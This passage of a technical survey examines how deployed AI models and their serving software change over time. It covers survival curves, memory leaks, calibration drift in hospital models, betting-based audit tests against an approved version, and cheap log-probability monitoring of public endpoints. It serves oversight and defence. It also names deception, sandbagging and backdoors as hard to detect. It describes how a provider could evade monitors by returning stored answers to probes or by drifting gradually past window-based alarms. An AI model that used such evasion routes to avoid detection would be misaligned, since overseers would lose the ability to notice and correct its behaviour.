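A frozen model that keeps receiving the same mix of requests should not become more dangerous with age. Its hazard could still rise if the requests changed. For example, people who want to misuse the model may find and share new ways around its safety training, making harmful answers more common each month. The hazard could also fall if the provider blocked those methods faster than people found them.

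It also isn't clear which age to use, and the choice matters because the hazard may rise with one measure of age and stay flat with another. A chatbot might have launched three years ago, received its current model two months ago and had its system prompt edited yesterday. For an agent, age could also mean the number of steps it has already taken in a task, because its chance of failing may depend on that number.

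### Survival curves for AI models

A related proposal, *AI Asset Survival in the Age of Exponential Tech* (Kundalia and Kavida, 2025), treats AI models as assets with a limited life. It recommends that companies estimate a survival curve S(t), the probability that a model still performs acceptably at age t. This is the reliability R(t) from above, with acceptable performance as the test of survival. The proposal is mainly for specialised models that companies run themselves, such as fraud detectors.

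A company would first choose a measure of performance and its lowest acceptable value. It would then collect the histories of earlier models, estimate the curve, and plan retraining or replacement before the point where the curve drops steeply. More elaborate versions would let the risk depend on changing conditions, such as the quality of incoming data.

Many models will leave service before they fail, which statisticians call censoring. Suppose a company deploys ten models. One fails in month 3. In month 5 the company replaces four others that still work, and in month 8 one of the remaining five fails. Counting two failures in ten gives a survival rate of 80%, but this treats the four replaced models as if they had lasted until month 8. Ignoring those four altogether gives 67%, which throws away the five months they did survive. The standard Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the survival rates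 at each failure, using only the models in service at the time:

S(8 months) = 9/10 × 4/5 = 72%

This is right only if the company replaced the four models for reasons unrelated to their risk of failing. If it replaced them because they seemed to be getting worse, the curve overstates how long models last. If it replaces every model after six months, its records contain no data on failures after that point.

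Pooling different models can also create a false pattern. If 50 badly tested chatbots each have a 10% chance of failing every month, and 50 well-tested ones each have a 1% chance, the group's hazard is 5.5% in the first month. After two years it is about 1.8%, because most of the badly tested chatbots have failed and left the group. The curve looks like infant mortality followed by a reliable middle age, even though each chatbot's monthly risk of failing stayed the same.

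Kundalia and Kavida also count a model as degraded when better ones appear. Their example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which newer models soon made uncompetitive. This matters for a company's budget but involves no drift, because GPT-3 could behave exactly as before and still fail a stricter standard. A survival curve for safety would have to separate changes in the model from changes in the standard, or it would show a model deteriorating when only the rules had become stricter.

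The proposal is conceptual, and its curve is illustrative rather than fitted to records of real models. Kundalia and Kavida concede that survival models trained on past data can't fully anticipate sudden changes in technology or regulation, and they recommend using these models for general direction rather than firm forecasts.

### Software that ages without wearing out

Ordinary software can age without physical wear. A program that runs for a long time may reserve memory and never release it, a fault known as a memory leak. The free memory shrinks until the program slows down or crashes. Restarting the program frees the memory, and operators can schedule the restart for a quiet hour.

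The software that runs language models also leaks memory. In *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in six set-ups for 36 hours each. Memory use rose in all of them. The three main set-ups leaked 1.8, 31 and 157 kilobytes an hour, which would add up to between 1 and 110 megabytes over 30 days.

All three set-ups used the same weights and did the same calculations to produce answers, so the leak was almost certainly in the surrounding software. When Cotroneo and Cukic repeated the run that had leaked 31 kilobytes an hour, this time with far fewer requests, the leak rose to 103 kilobytes an hour. Time since the last restart therefore seems to matter more than the number of requests, although Cotroneo and Cukic ran each set-up only once.

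Engineers can forecast when the memory will run out, just as they forecast a bearing's failure. If the fastest-leaking server had 8 gigabytes to spare, it would last

8,000,000 KB / 157 KB per hour ≈ 51,000 hours

or nearly six years. The measured leak was uncertain, with a 95% range of 33 to 228 kilobytes an hour, so the forecast runs from 4 to 28 years. That is wide, but it is enough to show that a monthly restart would be more than sufficient if the leak continued at this pace. Growth on that server came in jumps of several megabytes with long flat periods between them. Repeated jumps can still add up to a usable trend.

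Users would have noticed almost nothing during these runs, since response times and error rates hardly changed, so the operator has to measure memory directly. The ageing lasers were similar, in that their light stayed constant while their current rose.

When leaks are faster, the operator has to balance the disruption of a restart against the risk of a crash. *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* groups a UNIX system's past workloads into a few typical states, estimates how long the system stays in each, and assigns each a rate of resource use. The operator can then restart a busy server earlier than an idle one.

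Software can also fail at a fixed age. A US aviation directive in the Federal Register (2015) describes a counter in the Boeing 787's generator controls that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. If the crew had switched on all four main control units together, they would all shut down at once, and the aircraft would lose its alternating-current power in any phase of flight. The directive required operators to switch the power off at least every 120 days. A later directive published by the Department of Transportation replaced this routine with new software.

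The hazard rate for this fault is zero until day 248, when failure becomes certain. The generators would still have worked normally on day 247, so monitoring their output would have given no warning. Engineers could predict the failure only because they knew about the counter. Having four units was no protection either, because identical software started at the same moment doesn't fail independently. If the units did fail independently, each with a 1% chance per flight, all four would fail together only once in 100 million flights. Thousands of copies of one AI model that receive the same faulty update don't fail independently either.

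The monitoring itself can age in this way. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), a 787 left powered on for 51 days could lose the function that checks whether flight data are out of date. Pilots might then see an old airspeed reading displayed as current. Here too, the remedy was to switch the power off and on at regular intervals.

None of this is evidence that a language model's behaviour ages. A leak may crash the server or slow it down, but Cotroneo and Cukic did not test whether the model's answers changed. Restarting the server would not remove a harmful tendency in the weights, because the same weights would load again.

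### Hospital models and changing patients

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate risks such as a patient's risk of kidney injury. These models can get worse even if nobody modifies them, because the patients and their treatment change. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven kidney-injury models over nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but their calibration got worse. When a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk go on to have the injury.

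A model can still rank patients correctly when its calibration fails. Suppose it gives three patients risks of 5%, 10% and 20%, but better care has since halved their real risks to 2.5%, 5% and 10%. The order is still correct, but if doctors give a drug to everyone above 8%, they will treat the second patient, whose real risk is only 5%. A hospital that checked only the ranking would miss the problem.

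Other hospital models also got worse over time. One study used 1.83 million patient records from Maryland to test four models that predict deaths in hospital. The models stayed useful for more than a year after training, then slowly declined. In another study, which used British data from 2012 to 2019, researchers found strong evidence of decline in five models of heart surgery risk.

Hospitals can catch such changes because they eventually learn what happened to the patients. One method is a control chart, which compares the number of events with the number predicted and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set limit. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and its model predicts a 5% risk of kidney injury for each. The predicted total is 50 injuries a month, with a standard deviation of about 7 from chance alone. With the usual limit of three standard deviations, the alarm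 sounds at 71 injuries.

If the real risk rises to 5.7%, the hospital will see about 57 injuries among its 1,000 recorded outcomes each month, and the chart will take more than two years on average to raise the alarm. A CUSUM chart would take about eight months, with false alarms still decades apart. During those eight months, about 56 more patients would have the injury than the model predicted.

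The records can also be misleading. If a model warns of kidney injury and doctors change the patient's medicine in response, the injury may never happen. The warning then looks like an error in the patient's chart, even though it was useful. As doctors get better at acting on the warnings, the model will appear to exaggerate the risk more.

Hospital drift differs from most of the drift that worries chatbot developers. The frozen hospital model gives the same answer to the same patient data as it did on its first day, but the right answer has changed. A fixed set of test cases with their original answers would therefore show no change. Something similar can happen to a chatbot, for instance when a new drug makes its old medical advice dangerous. But if a chatbot begins to flatter its users, there is no later record, like a hospital's, to show which answers were flattery, so somebody has to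 judge the answers directly.

A hospital can usually restore calibration by retraining the model on data from recent patients, but the retrained model may have new faults. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates such models when they count as medical devices, and a significant change normally requires a new application. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and what risks the changes bring. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

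For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new patients if the updated model meets set limits for calibration in every age group. It would not cover extending the model from adults to children unless the manufacturer had included that change. Such plans work best for a model with one task and a short list of possible changes. An update to a general-purpose chatbot can affect thousands of behaviours, including some that its developer never thought to put in a plan.

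### Whether failure needs a physical cause

The obvious objection to the proposal is that an AI model has no physical failure mode. Each load on a cracked bearing opens the crack a little further, so engineers have a reason to expect more damage. If a chatbot flatters its users slightly more each month, no comparable process guarantees that the flattery will keep increasing. The trend could stop, or the next update could reverse it.

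The reply is that a forecast needs a stable path to failure, whatever the cause. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* says of recommendation systems that their wear-out "is not physical" but a decline in the quality of what they produce. Memory leaks and the 787's counter support the reply, because engineers can schedule a restart for both even though neither involves worn material. The counter follows a stable path to failure because its code stays the same, which makes it more predictable than a bearing.

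The evidence from hospital models supports the proposal less strongly. These models' decline is often slow enough to detect and correct, but its pace depends on patients, doctors and diseases. An event such as the COVID-19 pandemic can change a hospital's patients within weeks, and a forecast based on the previous five years would then be useless.

The reply is therefore correct, but the proposal still needs evidence for each kind of drift. A rising trend in one chatbot is not enough. Someone would have to show that several earlier models drifted in a similar way, then use those records to predict the failure of a model left out of the analysis. Mishra and colleagues do not attempt this, and status pages could not supply the data, because they record when a service stopped working, not how its answers changed beforehand. A provider that made every update in the same way might produce a consistent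 pattern of drift, but it could change its training method at any time, and the records of earlier versions would then be a poor guide to the next one.

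## Testing a model's behaviour against its approved version

A company that cannot predict when its model will fail can still check whether the model behaves as it did when the company approved it. The approved version is the last one to go through a full safety evaluation. If the current version behaves differently, that evaluation's results may no longer apply.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a model's behaviour has changed from that of its approved version. The test uses only the model's answers, so an outside auditor can run it without seeing the weights. It is intended for developers who keep fine-tuning a model after it has passed its evaluations, and for regulators who have certified a model and want to know whether the deployed version still matches it.

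### A bet that the two versions differ

The auditor sends the same prompt to both versions, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two sets of scores differ in some consistent way. After each prompt, the bettor's wealth W becomes:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))

Here b is the score of the approved version's answer and b′ the score of the current version's. The function φ is a small neural network that sets the bet. It learns from earlier prompts which scores have become more or less common. Its output always lies between −½ and ½, so the bettor can never lose everything on one prompt. The network must set each bet before it receives the new scores; otherwise it could profit from chance differences.

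Suppose the network has learned to score harmless answers 0.1 and toxic answers −0.1. If both versions' answers are harmless, or both are toxic, the wealth stays the same. It is multiplied by 1.2 if only the current version's answer is toxic, and by 0.8 if only the approved version's is. If the model hasn't changed, these last two outcomes are equally likely, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bettor's expected profit is zero.

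Suppose the model has become more toxic. In a batch of 100 prompts, there are 10 where only the current version's answer is toxic and 5 where only the approved version's answer is. This batch multiplies the wealth by 1.2¹⁰ × 0.8⁵, or about 2.

The auditor stops and reports a change as soon as

W ≥ 1/α

where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. With α at 5%, the limit is 20. Wealth that doubles with every batch passes 20 in the fifth batch, after at most 500 prompts. A smaller change takes longer to detect: wealth that grows 5% per batch passes 20 after 62 batches.

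### Why repeated checking does not inflate false alarms

With an ordinary statistical test, the auditor has to fix the number of prompts in advance and look at the result once. If the auditor instead checks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first result that looks significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%, because each extra check can produce one.

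The betting test lets auditors check the results as often as they like. If 1,000 auditors test unchanged models, each starting with a wealth of 1 and stopping with an alarm at 20, their combined wealth cannot exceed 1,000 on average, because their bets are fair. If more than 50 of them reached 20 on average, those auditors alone would hold more than 1,000. So on average at most 5% ever raise a false alarm, however long they continue. This result is called Ville's inequality.

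The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to one comparison of two versions. A company that starts a new test for each of twelve monthly updates could have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the limit from 20 to 240 would reduce the yearly risk to 5% or less, but wealth growing at 5% per batch would then take 113 batches to reach the limit.

*Who Drifted* (2026) compares a betting test with a rolling z-test, which repeatedly checks whether recent scores differ significantly from normal. The paper calls the z-test the industry default. On two datasets in which nothing had changed, the z-test raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs, and the betting test in 3%. A carefully calibrated older method also kept false alarms down, but it needed extra data for calibration and missed one of the subtler changes.

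### How much change to tolerate

Almost any update changes a model's scores a little, and with enough prompts the test will detect even a harmless difference. Richter and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, ε:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Much like the allowance in CUSUM, the division takes away a little at every step, so the bettor's wealth grows only if the change is large enough to outweigh it. In the example above, the wealth doubled with every 100 prompts. With ε at 0.005, it grows by only 23% per 100 prompts and takes 15 batches to reach 20. With ε at 0.01, it shrinks, so the auditor will probably never raise an alarm.

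The tolerance is hard to interpret because it is a limit on "neural net distance", the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce, which has no direct connection to harm. Richter and colleagues chose tolerances by comparison. For a strict one, they changed the settings that control how randomly Llama 3 picks its words and used the resulting distance from the original, 0.0038. However, some of their distance estimates kept growing as they used more data, so a tolerance estimated from a small sample may be stricter than the auditor intended.

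Because the test compares all the scores, not just their averages, it can detect a model that has become milder in most answers but much more toxic in a few. It also reacts to improvements, so after an alarm someone has to read the answers to see whether the model got better or worse. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a related method that tests only for declines in performance.

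### Experiments on toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B on 50,000 unsafe answers each, saving ten versions of each model along the way. They then compared each version with the original by giving both models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and scoring the answers with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. They ran the test 48 times per version, with up to 2,000 prompts each time and no tolerance for differences from the original.

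The test detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the versions of Llama 3 that had changed least, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

In the second experiment, which was closer to ordinary drift, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics and rewriting questions, and average toxicity rose. The version trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences became more toxic than another Llama 3 model that had been deliberately trained to refuse less. At the strictest tolerances, the test detected all five versions in each of 24 runs.

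At higher tolerances, the test should not have raised an alarm for versions within the limit. In two cases it did so in 3 of 24 runs, which is more than 5%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise at least three false alarms in about 12% of sets of 24 runs, so this is weak evidence of a fault.

The translation experiment shows how much the choice of tolerance matters. Richter and colleagues measured how much adding a few worked examples to the prompt changed Llama 3's translations, and used that difference as the tolerance. They compared Llama 3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages. Aya scored 0.30 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and Llama 3 scored 0.17. The test detected the difference after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs.

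The test detected no difference between larger models. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, 55% better than Llama 3 70B's 0.079, but ten runs of up to 600 prompts raised no alarm. The tolerance was eight times higher than before because adding examples to the prompt had improved the larger Llama model's score almost as much, to 0.121. A company that set the tolerance for a safety test this way could allow a serious deterioration just because rewording the prompt sometimes has an equally large effect.

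These models are old and small by current standards, and toxicity is comparatively easy to score. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable score for deception or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Their test also isn't designed to find a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

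Kaplan measured the precision of a different test on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer but still small model. The test used 30 fixed questions about self-interest, each worded in six ways. With the model's reasoning on, it could reliably detect a drop of about 3 percentage points in acceptable answers. With reasoning off, the answers varied more, and the drop had to be at least 6.5 points. Another test, which used 35 harmful requests, could reliably detect a change only if it was at least 11 to 23 points. If the model refused 87% of those requests before an update and 77% after, this test would probably miss the change.

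Halving the smallest change a test can detect takes four times as many questions. Kaplan found that a better judge model would help much less than adding questions, because scoring errors caused only 2 to 16% of the variability and most of the rest came from the tested model's randomness.

### The cost of detecting rare behaviour

Many of the most dangerous behaviours are rare, and most answers then contain almost no information about them. For the best possible change-point method, the average delay is roughly

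delay ≈ ln(average run length) / KL

The delay and the run length are both in probes, meaning test questions put to the model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence of the change one probe provides on average. If the rate of harmful answers rises from p to q,

KL = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For a rise from 2% to 3%, KL is 0.0022. If the company accepts one false alarm per 100,000 probes, the delay is 11.5/0.0022, or about 5,200 probes. The same calculation for other rates gives:

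| Rate of harmful answers | Probes needed to detect the rise |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 260 |
| 2% to 3% | 5,200 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 30,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 300,000 |

When the behaviour is ten times rarer, detecting a doubling in its rate takes about ten times as many probes or more. Reducing false alarms from one per 100,000 probes to one per million makes each delay only 20% longer.

These figures are optimistic because they assume a sudden change, independent answers and a monitor that is given both rates in advance. A betting network has to learn what has changed while it bets, so it needs more probes.

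Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, and the company sends it 1,000 probes a day. Detecting a rise in the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.2% would take a month. If users' questions resemble the probes, the chatbot would give about 30,000 extra harmful answers during that month. Scoring real conversations would produce as many scores as a month of probes in under an hour, but if the share of harmful answers rose, the company could not tell whether the model or its users had changed.

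Testers can also save probes by choosing questions that provoke the behaviour more often. If a set of difficult prompts draws harmful answers 10% of the time before the change and 20% after it, 260 probes are enough. The result could show that the model had become easier to misuse, but not how often ordinary users receive harmful answers.

### Why the reference must be the approved version

Suppose an approved model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts, and the company blocks any update that raises the rate by more than one percentage point. Over the next year it makes ten updates that each add half a point. All ten pass if the company compares each update with the version just before it, and the rate reaches 7%, five points above the approved level. Comparing each update with the approved version would block the third, which would bring the rate to 3.5%.

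Comparing with the approved version also takes fewer probes, because the differences are larger. By the formula above, detecting the first half-point rise, from 2% to 2.5%, takes about 19,500 probes, while detecting the whole rise from 2% to 7% takes about 300.

Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep when it occurs in drug trials. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, the standard can fall a little with every approval. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

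In the simulation, an update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure it lowered. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the policy compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start. Policies that compared each update with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

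Comparing updates only with the first version is not safe either. In another simulation, the software improved for a long time and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that compared updates only with the original version did about as badly as approving everything, because an update could be much worse than its predecessor and still be acceptable next to the original. Similarly, a chatbot's rate of harmful answers could fall from 2% to 0.5% and then rise to 2.5%, which is five times its recent rate but only half a percentage point above the original one. A company should therefore also compare each update with the best version it has approved since the first.

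Even with the right references, some bad updates will pass by chance. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the errors of separate approval tests can accumulate and let performance decline gradually. *RADE* proposes counting changed outcomes, but only between consecutive versions, so a company using this count would need a second comparison to detect slow drift.

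The right reference also depends on the question. Kaplan wanted to isolate the effect of harmful training data, so the main comparison was with a model fine-tuned on correct medical advice. That model refused 79% of harmful requests, and the one fine-tuned on harmful advice refused 62%, a difference of about 16 points before rounding. Someone deciding whether the model was still as safe as when it was approved would need to compare it with the original model, which refused 87%, and count the full 25-point drop, whatever its cause.

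These tests require the approved version to remain available. An auditor can store its answers in advance, but the betting network must not bet on an answer it has already learned from, so the stock gradually runs out. *Test Before You Deploy* points out that providers rarely reveal exact version identifiers for models that run on their servers. An outside company may therefore not know which version it has been comparing with.

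### Continuous monitoring or a test at every update

Xie argues that companies should monitor deployed models continuously, much as factories monitor a production line. Each completed interaction would receive a score for safety, reliability or some other property, and a change-point method would raise an alarm if it detected a change in the scores. After an alarm, the company could review the system, switch to a fallback or suspend the affected feature. It would also have to remeasure error rates before relying on them again.

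The main reason to monitor continuously is that behaviour can change between model updates. Xie also warns that interactions are not independent. If one user rephrases the same dangerous request ten times, the ten bad scores could set off a false alarm, as related sensor readings can. Xie's article is a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't show how well such monitoring would work on a real chatbot.

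The rival view is that testing every update before release is enough. A frozen model does not degrade with use, so a company that tests every change has no reason to repeat the tests afterwards. These tests can also prevent harm by stopping a bad update before it reaches users. A provider could run 30,000 probes in parallel before a release instead of spreading them over a month of live use.

*Test Before You Deploy* gives an example of such a release test for a coding assistant. The assistant would have to pass more than 95% of its database tests, format all its structured output correctly and produce no security violations. The paper also reports a small trial that ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next, although the model name had not changed.

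The researchers suspect an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could also be the explanation. A model that fails one time in five will pass three runs in a row about half the time. A release test with so few runs would miss many faults and block some good updates. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

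Testing at every update is not enough, because behaviour can change without an update that the tester knows about. This happened in 2025 through faults in Anthropic's servers. One fault misdirected requests, and no test of the model itself before release would have found it. A provider therefore needs thorough tests before each planned change and a smaller continuous check on the live system. A company that builds on someone else's model depends more on the continuous check.

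Rao and colleagues write that testing before release is now common, but methods for monitoring deployed systems are still immature. According to *Test Before You Deploy*, providers publish release notes but rarely disclose which behaviours have become worse.

### Monitoring duties in law and official guidance

The EU's AI Act requires some monitoring after release. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to check that the systems still comply with the Act. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include some that employers use to select staff, but a general chatbot is not high-risk just because many people use it. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to evaluate those models and report serious incidents.

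The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring articles as applicable since August 2, 2026 to high-risk AI in certain products that other EU safety laws cover.

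The Act originally called for a harmonised monitoring plan. The European Commission proposed to remove that requirement and give companies more flexibility, according to a summary from the Council of the European Union. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Article 72 does not prescribe a statistical test, a rate of false alarms or a reference version. A provider could therefore compare its system with either the approved version or last month's, but only the first comparison would be likely to reveal ten small changes in the same direction.

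In the United States, Rao and colleagues' report for NIST describes the problem but imposes no duties. It calls repeated testing after deployment necessary, yet lists how often to monitor as an open question and finds no trusted standards for monitoring. One workshop participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". A separate White House memorandum, which applies to federal agencies, refers to continuous monitoring.

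Betting-based tests could suit regulators because the evidence remains valid whenever they look at it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that nobody had yet used such methods to judge whether a company's monitoring evidence is good enough.

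## Hourly monitoring of 189 public model endpoints

Outside researchers can check a provider's model for unannounced changes by asking it the same questions again later. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 this way. Its best-known test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

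All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a second test with 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On this view, GPT-4's default guess had changed, but it had lost no ability.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. With these included, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June version labelled 98.7% of all the numbers composite. The March version probably scored well by spotting easy composites and guessing "prime" for the rest. More than four-fifths of the composites in the range Chen and colleagues sampled are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the critics had left out numbers with such small factors. The June version also no longer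 reasoned step by step when asked to, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

A change in a model's habits can do as much damage as a lost ability. A model that could still recognise dangerous requests but no longer refused them would be as unsafe as one that couldn't recognise them. But the prime-number test does show that a one-sided set of questions can mislead. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a safety test made up only of dangerous requests.

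Finding out when a change happened requires frequent tests, which are expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### One letter in, one token out

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made monitoring far cheaper by sending the single letter "x" and requesting one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities, for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. If the top token's probability falls from 60% to 55%, the text will usually look the same, but the returned log probability will fall from −0.51 to −0.60.

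The letter "x" works as a probe even though it has nothing to do with safety or any other topic. Fine-tuning and similar modifications typically alter all of a model's weights, which slightly changes its response to almost any prompt.

Log probabilities also vary when the model has not changed, because servers process many users' requests together and spread them over different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages from two samples of readings:

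S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

n is the number of different tokens across the two samples, āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in one sample, and b̄ᵢ is its average in the other. If three tokens average −0.7, −1.5 and −3.0 in one sample and −0.8, −1.3 and −3.3 in the other, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and S is 0.2. A token missing from a reading gets the lowest log probability in that reading, since its true value can't be higher. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

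A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. The researchers pool the readings, shuffle them into two new groups of the same size, and recalculate S, repeating this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the real S should be typical of the shuffled values. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles give an S at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1%. The shuffled groups contain the endpoint's usual noise, so the test adjusts to it automatically.

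### Accuracy and cost

To measure how small a change the test can detect, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It contains 290 variants, 58 for each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some variants were fine-tuned on ordinary conversations for 1 to 512 steps, and others had random noise added to their weights or some of their weights removed.

The researchers compared their test with two others. MET compares 50-token answers to 25 prompts, and MMLU-ALG compares scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, which is roughly the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

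| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are at GPT-4.1's prices. The new method's lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% ranges overlap (0.864 to 0.958 against 0.802 to 0.944), but the method costs less than a thousandth as much as either rival. It was also more sensitive to small changes, reaching an AUC of 0.9 when only about one in 1,000 of a model's weights was missing, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and half for MET.

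All three methods had trouble detecting updates made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers had deliberately kept these updates subtle, so a LoRA update meant to change a model's behaviour would probably be easier to detect.

### The field study

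Chauvin and colleagues then sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints run by 10 providers. The study lasted more than four months, though they did not monitor every endpoint for the whole period.

Run hourly at a 5% false-alarm rate, the permutation test would give about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so the researchers used a stricter rule for the alarm. Each hour, they calculated S between the latest 24 readings and the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

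This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The endpoints' tracking times totalled 42.8 years, so there was about one alarm per endpoint every 14 months. Even if every alarm was false, the average run length would be about 10,000 hourly readings.

The rate varied between providers. Fireworks had nine suspected changes in 4.1 years of combined tracking, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 years, although shifts smaller than 1.0 would not have counted. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly available weights, which users might expect to be especially stable because anyone can keep a copy of the original file.

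The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many real changes the rule missed.

The method also depends on the providers' cooperation. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, which made the monitoring more expensive. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the letter "x" and return a stored answer.

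### Why neighbouring windows miss a slow change

The alarm compares each day with the day before, so it can detect a sudden change but is almost blind to a gradual one. Suppose every token's log probability moves by 1.0 in total. If this happens all at once, S reaches 1.0 when one window lies entirely before the change and the other entirely after it. If the same change builds up evenly over six months, or about 182 days, the two windows differ by only

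1.0 / 182 ≈ 0.0055

The slower the change, the larger it must be to trigger the alarm. Ignoring noise, the figures are:

| Time over which the change builds up | Largest S for a total shift of 1.0 | Total shift needed for S to reach 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 day | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 2 days | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 days | 0.1 | 10 |
| 6 months | 0.0055 | 182 |

A shift of 10 would mean that probabilities had typically changed by a factor of 22,000. A provider could therefore move another tenth of requests, rather than users, to a new model each day and replace the old one completely in ten days without triggering the alarm.

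Lowering the limit would not solve the problem. If a token's log probability normally varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 0.1, chance alone makes S about 0.023. The six-month drift would raise it to about 0.0235, a difference far too small to notice. The comparison with the recent average makes the drift even harder to detect, because a steady drift soon raises that average too.

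Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement. But if CUSUM used the same day-to-day differences, any allowance above 0.0055 would cancel the drift every day and keep the sum near zero. CUSUM needs readings that stay high after a change, but the difference between neighbouring windows drops again as soon as both come after it.

Nearly all of the 37 suspected changes must therefore have happened within a few days. The study shows that sudden changes are fairly common, but it provides no evidence that gradual ones are rare.

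### Comparing with the first window

The alternative is to compare every new window with the first one. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call this a fixed window, as opposed to a sliding window that moves with the data. The six-month drift would then add up, contributing 0.1 to the difference after 18 days, 0.5 after three months and 1.0 after six.

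With the limit still at 1.0, the alarm would come only at the end of the six months. On the steady endpoint in the example, where chance makes S about 0.023, a limit of 0.1 would be safe and would give an alarm within three weeks. A noisier endpoint would need a higher limit.

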